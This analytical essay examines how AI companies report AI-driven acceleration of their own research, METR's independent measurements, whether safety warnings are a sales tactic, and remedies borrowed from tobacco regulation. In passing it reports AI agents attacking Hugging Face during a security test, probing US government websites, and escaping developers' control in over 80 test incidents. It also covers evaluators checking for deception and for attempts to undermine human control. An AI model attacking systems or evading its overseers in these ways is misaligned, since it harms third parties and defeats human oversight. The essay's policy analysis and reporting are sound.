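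A developer whose progress had exactly doubled could therefore have met Anthropic's threshold while falling far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. By the simple formula above, AI would have to do half of the work instantly for a twofold speed-up and four fifths of it for a fivefold one. Each company chose its own threshold, so whether it can announce that a model is below the threshold depends partly on where it set it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has a level for models that make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate.

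Google has made its best-known claims on calls with investors. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed. By April 2025 he put the share at well over 30 percent. These figures cover all of Google's software and can include short automatic code suggestions that an engineer accepts, so investors can learn little from them about whether Gemini is improving faster. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as saying in September 2026 that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

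Meta has been vaguer. In a public letter published the day Meta reported its results in July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that its systems had begun to improve themselves and called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". He gave no measurement of it. Investors could take the statement as a sign of progress, while regulators could take it as a reason not to hurry.

The table sets the main claims in order. "Up" means that the company made AI's effect on its research look larger.

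| Date | Company | Main audience | Claim | Who measured it | Up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Google | Investors | AI generated over a quarter of new code | Google | Up |
| July 2025 | Meta | Public and investors | Systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly | Meta, no figure | Up, with a qualification |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Public | Claude wrote over 80% of added code; eight times as much code per engineer | Anthropic | Up, with a warning that the increase overstates the gain |
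| August 2026 | Anthropic | Public and safety reviewers | Acceleration of less than a factor of 2 | Anthropic | Down |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Public | Reached an "automated research intern" | OpenAI | Up, though people often had to help |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Public | Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D | Anthropic, using its own models | Up |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | System card readers | No sustained twofold speed-up | Anthropic | Down |
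| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic | Investors | Claude wrote over 90% of code; over 45 times as much code per engineer | Anthropic, unverified | Up |
| 9 November 2026 | Anthropic | System card readers | Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, with some uncertainty | Anthropic | Down |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Investors and the SEC | Threshold met, based on expected progress | Anthropic | Up |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Lawmakers | AI may soon build its successors unaided, so the law should limit the pace | Amodei's judgement | Up |

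Anthropic's claims of a smaller speedup all appear in its safety documents, as the two-audience problem predicts. But in those documents the company has to say whether it has crossed a particular threshold, and for most of the year it believed it hadn't. In the essays and the prospectus, it could choose which figures to present.

### What outsiders have measured

METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, has tried to measure how much AI helps programmers by randomly choosing the tasks on which they may use it, so that the results don't depend on people's impressions of their own speed. But METR (2026) reported in February that its latest trial no longer gave a reliable signal. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial was probably missing some of the people AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50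 an hour, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once. It thought AI was probably helping programmers more than before, but could not say how much.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are too few for a general estimate, but the gap between the agents' engineering and their judgement fits OpenAI's account of agents that still need help.

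Outside evidence on OpenAI's models is limited. METR said its June 2026 estimate of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could finish was not robust, and it had already warned that its tests were unreliable for tasks longer than 16 hours. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Those results measure how well a model performs on tests, so they could stay flat even if the model were helping researchers work faster.

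Outsiders have looked much more closely at Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and judged that its conclusion on automated R&D lacked adequate support. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its size and wording, and because people find such things hard to judge. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

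METR then sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

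The result depended heavily on METR's method. Reasonable alternatives gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR thought either that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other developers tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. It also warned that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index could instead understate the change if automating more research speeds up progress further.

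METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster, the explanation Todd had suggested in May. It guessed, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Staff using the best internal model reported being, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people had answered quickly and speeding up individuals doesn't necessarily speed up the company. Both figures could still be right. If AI made 52 percent of the research 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the research overall would go 1.9 times as fast.

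### Selective reporting and its innocent explanations

The best-documented case of selective reporting is in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version, and METR calculated that its figures implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, according to Zinner. The public version's "less than a factor of 2" was true, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2, and METR thought that this version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold by then.

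This does not show that Anthropic privately accepted that it had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not crossed it by 15 July. Mowshowitz reports that in November, after reading METR's findings on the months since July, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it by that point. METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. But a company that knows its figure is 1.97 can publish the figure with its uncertainty, and Anthropic published only which side of the threshold it was on.

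The redactions are also documented, because METR had negotiated the right to disclose them. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might give rivals a roadmap.

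His explanation is plausible, though outsiders can't test it without seeing the redacted passages. A cigarette company could also have called its research a trade secret. But Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish its main conclusion and its criticism of the August report, five days before Anthropic announced in a filing that it had met the threshold. A company trying to hide the acceleration would have had more reason to redact that conclusion and criticism.

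The difference between the November system card and the S-1 also has an innocent explanation, since a single model can fall short of a threshold that the company expects to cross. The code figures are harder to excuse because Anthropic knew by June that such counts exaggerate productivity, yet later gave investors a much larger one. It had a commercial reason to do so, because the figure helps it sell Claude as a programming tool.

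None of this meets the three-part test. Anthropic never denied that AI was speeding up its research, and nobody has found it paying others to cast doubt on the evidence. Nobody has examined OpenAI, Google or Meta as closely, so there is no comparable way to tell whether they presented evidence selectively.

Even at Anthropic, METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR did obtain test scores for several unreleased models, and these changed its result. Its estimate was higher than the 1.7-times acceleration that Anthropic had estimated in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed the difference to the newer models. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had not otherwise sped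 up.

Outsiders also can't see the forecasts behind Anthropic's decision about the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic redacted them and hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted that analysis too. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its own report within weeks on how fast it is progressing.

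## Are the companies' own warnings a sales tactic?

Amodei has asked lawmakers to slow down a technology that his own company sells, and critics suspect that warnings like his are good for business. They make three accusations, which people often treat as one. A warning may advertise the product, because an AI that could threaten humanity sounds capable of doing office work. It may draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. Or it may frighten governments into passing rules that shut out smaller rivals.

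A company could do any one of these without the others. It could also do all of them while fully believing its warnings, so showing that a warning was useful to the company doesn't show that it was insincere. A company would be running the tobacco campaign in reverse only if its managers privately thought the danger was small, publicly called it large, and paid to spread the alarm.

### Do warnings sell the product?

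According to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, fear is "the ultimate sales pitch". In 2019 OpenAI said its model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release. It later released the model, and the episode mainly made people more curious about the company. In 2026 Anthropic said much the same about Mythos, which had found unknown security flaws in several operating systems. Anthropic gave access only to a few vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, and publicised the decision with a video while preparing to sell shares. Research going back to the 1940s suggests that people who admit a weakness in their argument are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical listeners.

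GPT-2 did no notable harm after its release, whereas Mythos had found real flaws that criminals could have used. The warning about Mythos was also good publicity, but that doesn't make it false.

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls this style of publicity "doom trolling". His *Dear AI Companies* compares Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* to an imaginary report in which Ford worries that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, but says it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if AI companies believe their products might cause widespread harm, they should stop making them and try to stop everyone else, and that if they don't believe it, they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders.

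The dilemma leaves out a company whose managers think that the danger is real and that others will build AI anyway. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, Smith (2026) gives this as one of two reasons someone might build a technology they thought could wipe out humanity, the other being the hope that AI will make them immortal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that if Anthropic's side stopped, authoritarian states would get there first. This excuse deserves suspicion because every developer can use it at once to justify carrying on, but a person can honestly believe it.

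Newport wants AI companies to explain the benefits of their products, justify the costs, and affirm that they don't intend to cause a catastrophe. That is good advice if, as he believes, companies can build very useful AI without moving towards catastrophe. Managers who followed it without believing this would be keeping quiet about a danger they had privately acknowledged, as oil companies did in their advertorials.

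The stock market offers some evidence that warnings don't hurt sales. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, and that Claude had sped this up. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, to $98.85. They had dipped below their $83 offer price the week before. One morning's trading can't show why people bought, but investors evidently didn't treat Amodei's call to restrict the company as bad news.

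### Do they distract from present harms?

The most direct comparison with tobacco comes from AlgorithmWatch, a group that reports on automated decision-making in Europe. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) contrasts the cigarette makers at the Plaza Hotel, who asked for more evidence of current harm, with AI executives, who talk about future harm. In early 2023, European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. In March, Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it.

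Kayser-Bril points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European Commission one from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In a speech in September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives had a secret plan and thinks they more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it.

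The strategy is somewhat older than he suggests. The tobacco industry also directed attention elsewhere, by paying for good research on asbestos and blaming air pollution for lung cancer. AI executives are unusual in directing attention to the future dangers of their own products.

Kayser-Bril shows that officials changed the subject, but they had other reasons to do so. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and AI could do far more in 2023 than in 2016. The EU also passed the AI Act in 2024, with rules on present-day uses such as hiring, although Kayser-Bril says von der Leyen later pushed to weaken much of it.

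If companies were using future dangers as a distraction, we would expect the ones accused of present harm to warn the loudest. Kayser-Bril's example of companies demanding more evidence is a March 2026 trial in which experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. But Meta has been among the least willing to warn of extinction. Google fits his account better, since it owns both YouTube and DeepMind, whose head has backed Amodei's call to slow down.

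OpenAI and Anthropic have recently talked more about lost jobs and cyberattacks than about extinction. In January 2026 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, which would be an odd choice for someone trying to distract people from AI's effect on workers. But OpenAI's former economic researchers thought the company had become reluctant to publish on that subject, and a general warning causes a company less trouble than a measured result.

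### Do they invite rules that shut out rivals?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was replying to Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* that Sacks also held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

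The argument is strongest about fixed costs. An audit that costs $20 million would barely affect a company with $50 billion in revenue, but would ruin one with $30 million. The largest developers can also afford to help write the rules. According to Freedom Bunker, the start-up founder Le Pogam adds that Amodei writes at length about making AI behave well but never about the officials who would have the power to shut it down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies".

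Amodei's November proposals answer part of this. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants the law to cover only companies building the most advanced models. States could set stricter rules, companies would remain liable for damage, and officials could block developers, including Anthropic, from training or releasing a model. Most of these rules would not apply to start-ups that build products on other companies' models.

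A company trying to catch up with the leaders would still face the rules just as it began to compete, though the leaders had grown without them. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He also wrote that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition authorities would normally object if rivals agreed to develop their products more slowly. Whatever its purpose, such an agreement would tend to preserve the companies' current ranking, with Anthropic near the top.

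One leaked document suggests that Anthropic was not trying to use regulation to crush its competitors. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #191* that the company had been showing members of Congress a draft bill that was similar to the FRONTIER Act, an existing proposal, but weaker. A company that hoped to crush its competitors would have little reason to propose a weaker bill. The draft looks more like ordinary lobbying for rules the company could accept.

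Critics can object to the companies' warnings without questioning their sincerity. In 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, published a letter warning of a "limited window" to prepare for cyberattacks carried out by AI. They asked governments to pay for cyber defence and to give hospitals and water utilities access to defensive AI. JB Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, answered that the industry had spent years fighting regulation and now wanted help with the danger it had created, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants*. He said that if the threat justifies urgent public action, it also justifies binding rules and independent oversight.

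Branch's charge fits some companies better than others. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic ended up cautiously favouring it. But some politicians think Anthropic's proposals are far too mild. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's second essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

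### The case that the fear is genuine

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls all these stories "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the founders were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb".

For outside opinion, he relies partly on a survey by Grace and colleagues of researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. He says over half saw at least a 10 percent chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. Smith, reading a chart of 800 answers from what appears to be the same survey, puts the share at about a third. Grace and colleagues report 38 to 51 percent, depending on the question. Any of these figures would show that the worry is common among people with no AI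 company to promote.

Alexander also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's highest prize for their work on the methods behind modern AI. Both now publicly warn of its dangers, though Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with them, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

AI companies didn't invent the fear, but they could still exploit it, much as the tobacco industry supported Hueper's sound research because it was useful to the industry. Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that independent campaigners gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" by insisting that the technology was about to change the world.

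Some former employees put their own money at risk to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably also giving up millions. According to *Prospect*'s *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he wrote that AI developers sincerely fear their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. The article's explanation is that the industry has spent years presenting itself as a group of geniuses with incomprehensible powers and has come to believe its own myth. If that is right, the staff sincerely believe in a danger that is exaggerated.

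The founders' early statements are harder to explain as a sales tactic. Amodei was discussing the threat from superintelligence in October 2013, when he didn't work in technology. Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" in 2014. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and asked governments to regulate it.

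Alexander's best evidence is what people said in private. In 2017 Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired to advise OpenAI on policy, showed executives a plan for avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race. It involved a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei publicly proposed something similar nine years later. Someone only pretending to be afraid would have had little reason to discuss the problem in an internal meeting. Hedley also recalled that Greg Brockman kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

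Someone who sincerely warns of a danger can still use the warning commercially later. Altman said in 2023 that humanity faced an existential risk, but by that November he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct. In September 2024 he published an essay on the coming age of AI that didn't mention extinction. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that two years later he agreed with Amodei that the industry should "pace the frontier". He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed. Or he may have believed in the danger throughout and mentioned it only when it suited him, which would be selective reporting of his own opinion.

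Alexander's claim that the plot would be foolish has some support. Smith compares AI companies to a door-to-door salesman who warns that his microwave will paralyse your family and might destroy the human race. The warnings have also caused political trouble. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) describes Sacks's attack as the latest sign of frustration that had been building for months. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Trump then refused to slow AI down in September 2026. Marcus thinks the talk of world-changing power made the government keener to control the technology, which would make the warnings a poor way to get favourable treatment.

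But Smith's salesman is talking to a family, while Anthropic also has to persuade investors and businesses, who may conclude that a product able to replace half of junior office staff is worth buying. Companies also run foolish publicity campaigns, so a bad result doesn't prove that the warnings weren't planned as publicity. The accusers also have interests of their own. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, says the claim that safety is merely a commercial tactic is convenient for people who want AI to develop as fast as possible.

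### What did the companies give up?

The table sets out how a company would probably behave under each motive. A company can have several at once.

| Main motive | What we would expect | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere concern | The same warnings in private, and real sacrifices to reduce the danger | OpenAI's internal discussions in 2017; training delays in 2026 | Anthropic's loosened pledge to pause |
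| Advertising | Warnings that peak before fundraising and cost few sales | Mythos publicity before Anthropic sold shares | Anthropic kept warning after the sale and held back new models |
| Distraction | Loud warnings about the future from companies accused of present harm | Officials' change of subject in 2023 | Meta plays down the future danger; others warn about jobs |
| Shutting out rivals | Support for strict rules that small companies can't afford | A slowdown would preserve the leaders' position | Anthropic's weaker draft bill; proposals that exempt smaller companies |

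Expensive actions are better evidence of sincerity than statements, but only if they cost more than the publicity is worth. Suppose a company is deciding whether to delay a model for safety. Cynical managers will delay only if the publicity is worth more than the delay costs, while managers who believe in the danger will also count the value of the added safety. If the publicity is worth 4 and the added safety is worth 5, both kinds would accept a delay costing 3, and neither would accept one costing 10. A delay is evidence of sincerity only if it costs between 4 and 9, because only sincere managers would accept it.

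OpenAI's pauses came after serious failures. In July 2026 a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). In September it stopped training its latest models after its agents probed US government websites, and said it would resume only when it was confident in new safeguards, according to the Associated Press. Such pauses are expensive, but a cynical company might also stop training after its product attacked someone. The pauses are stronger evidence that the danger is real than that OpenAI's managers are unusually principled.

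OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, its planned flagship, because the model did not reliably behave as intended. Customers might not have wanted it either. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #188* that OpenAI still released a new model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as good as Astra and much cheaper.

Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). A company that valued safety above its market position would have kept the pledge, although Anthropic's managers could answer that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead.

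Anthropic began its six-week training delay in November without waiting for other companies and without an incident forcing it to. It also held back new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and related work. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Meanwhile, Google released four Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November.

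This is the strongest evidence of sincerity at any of the companies, but the sacrifice was limited. Anthropic had already sold its shares, smaller experiments continued, and the share price rose on the news, so the publicity may have been quite valuable. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to require. He also describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them as it dropped the pledge.

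Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious.

### Why don't Meta and Nvidia join in?

If fear sold AI, Nvidia would profit as much as anyone, because it supplies chips to most of the industry. Yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. According to Mowshowitz, Huang now treats safety as an engineering problem that he expects developers to solve. When Zuckerberg was asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, he said "more hysterical". Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg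 urged Musk to tone down his warnings in 2014, partly because he didn't want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm.

These executives behave as though warnings are bad for business, which rules out a plot by the whole industry but not a sales tactic by the companies that do warn. A chip maker fears limits on exports, and a developer of open models fears limits on release, so both would object to the warnings whether Anthropic and OpenAI were sincere or trying to gain an advantage.

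Tobacco memos show executives planning to create doubt, but no public document shows a manager at either AI company planning to use fear to win customers or handicap rivals. That may be because nobody planned it, or because no court has yet made the companies hand over their files. Amodei says Anthropic will delay training again if its safety work isn't good enough by January 2027, and its decision should provide some further evidence. A second delay would be stronger evidence that the warnings are sincere if Google had pulled ahead and Anthropic's share price had fallen.

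## Which remedies worked before, and how should an outsider weigh a company's claim?

Outsiders learned what cigarette makers privately believed only after a leak and court orders. Governments and courts then tried other remedies, including payments, published corrections, limits on meetings with officials and rules on disclosing research funding. Most of these came decades after the first false denials, and only some have an equivalent for AI companies.

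### What limited the tobacco campaign

The forced release of tobacco companies' documents was probably the most effective remedy, because later remedies depended on what the documents showed. They provided much of the evidence for Judge Kessler's finding of fraud. They probably had less effect on smokers, because almost all Americans already accepted the link between smoking and lung cancer by 1990, before the 1994 leak.

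In the 1998 settlement with 46 states, the tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop advertising on billboards and with cartoon characters, and to close the Tobacco Institute, the Council for Tobacco Research and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They also raised the price of a pack by about 45 cents almost at once, and sales fell the next year. The clearest health benefit therefore came from higher prices rather than from correcting the record. The industry also continued to fund research. Philip Morris began a new programme of research grants in 2000, and in 2017 Philip Morris International, by then a separate company, promised about $80 million a year to a new foundation to fund research on ending smoking.

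Kuh (2026), in *Law and Climate Disinformation*, writes that the tobacco settlements "certainly did not deter" oil companies' campaign against climate science, and ExxonMobil was still questioning human responsibility for warming more than a decade later. The settlements may have deterred other companies from starting such campaigns, but nobody can count those companies.

Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrective statements about the harms of smoking and second-hand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine, and low-tar cigarettes. The appeals court struck out a sentence in which the companies would have admitted deliberately deceiving the public. Because of appeals, the statements did not begin to appear in newspapers and on television until November 2017, eleven years after her ruling. By then few Americans still held the false beliefs that the statements corrected.

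Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise officials to meet the industry only when necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships with it. More than 180 countries and other parties have joined the treaty, but the United States has signed without ratifying it. Each government enforces the article on itself, so a government that the industry already influences may ignore it.

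Journals now commonly ask researchers to disclose who funded them. Most of the reviews of second-hand smoke that Barnes and Bero examined did not state their funding sources. Disclosure lets a reader discount a study, but it does not change the study's conclusion or reveal results that a sponsor left unpublished.

### Which remedies reach AI companies

Prosecutors can already demand an AI company's records. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026 and sued it on 16 November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

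OpenAI may have had reasons to leave out some incidents, such as their being trivial or still under investigation. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 incidents are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI has been transparent about the incident, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Even so, a subpoena produced a figure three times the public one within about seven weeks, whereas outsiders waited about forty years for the tobacco papers.

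Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices. An order to change practices could work like the 1998 settlement's limits on conduct, but no AI company is under one yet.

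American law also protects some misleading statements. Many states let defendants quickly end lawsuits that aim to silence public debate, and oil companies have tried to use these laws in the climate cases. Kuh explains the limits with an example from the drafters of a model law, in which a mattress shop could use the protection for organising a petition against a new school but not for lying in its advertisements. In December 2024 a California court refused to end several climate cases this way because it treated the companies' alleged misrepresentations as claims about a product.

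By that reasoning, a state could more easily punish an AI company for misleading its customers about safety than for telling legislators that progress is slow. California's exception also covers statements made to win regulatory approval, but American developers do not need approval to release a model. Securities law covers what they tell investors. The law is therefore weakest on what companies tell legislators, the audience to whom the two-audience problem predicts they will understate progress.

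Securities law also provides the closest equivalent to a corrective statement. Anthropic gave investors a prompt correction about its acceleration threshold in its November 2026 amendments to its S-1, whereas smokers waited eleven years after a court ruling for theirs. A similar rule for the public would require a company to announce such a correction to the people who read its earlier safety reports.

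No AI treaty has an equivalent of Article 5.3. The companies themselves signed the main American agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, and promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Copying Article 5.3 in full would be hard to justify, because its guidelines are based on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled. Governments use AI and need to learn from the people who build it. They could still publish records of their meetings with AI companies and stop officials from holding shares in them.

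### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can let outsiders see evidence before a lawsuit forces it to. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic compares the arrangement to government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks, although its programme is voluntary and banks cannot remove their inspectors.

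The terms look stricter than those of METR's earlier study of AI R&D automation, for which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that METR admitted readers have to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal.

OpenAI started its own programme on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine human control. The table compares METR's access at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

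| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Free discussion only with pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking in substance with others |
| Publishing | Anthropic cannot block a report | Apollo can publish what staff told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
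| Redactions | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Explaining the limits | METR can say what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees | Apollo can say how redactions or a refusal to confirm affected its conclusions |

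In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that none of these evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but says it falls short of Altman's pledge.

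Evaluators at the lowest of the three levels in Anthropic's programme, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish. If Anthropic approved only the reassuring reports, readers would get a skewed picture even if every report were accurate, like the policymaker who sees three studies out of twenty.

Payment is another weak point. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business at a laboratory should assess it, a rule that would exclude Accenture. But small non-profits also need funding, and a government levy on all developers would provide it without making them depend on the company they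 were assessing.

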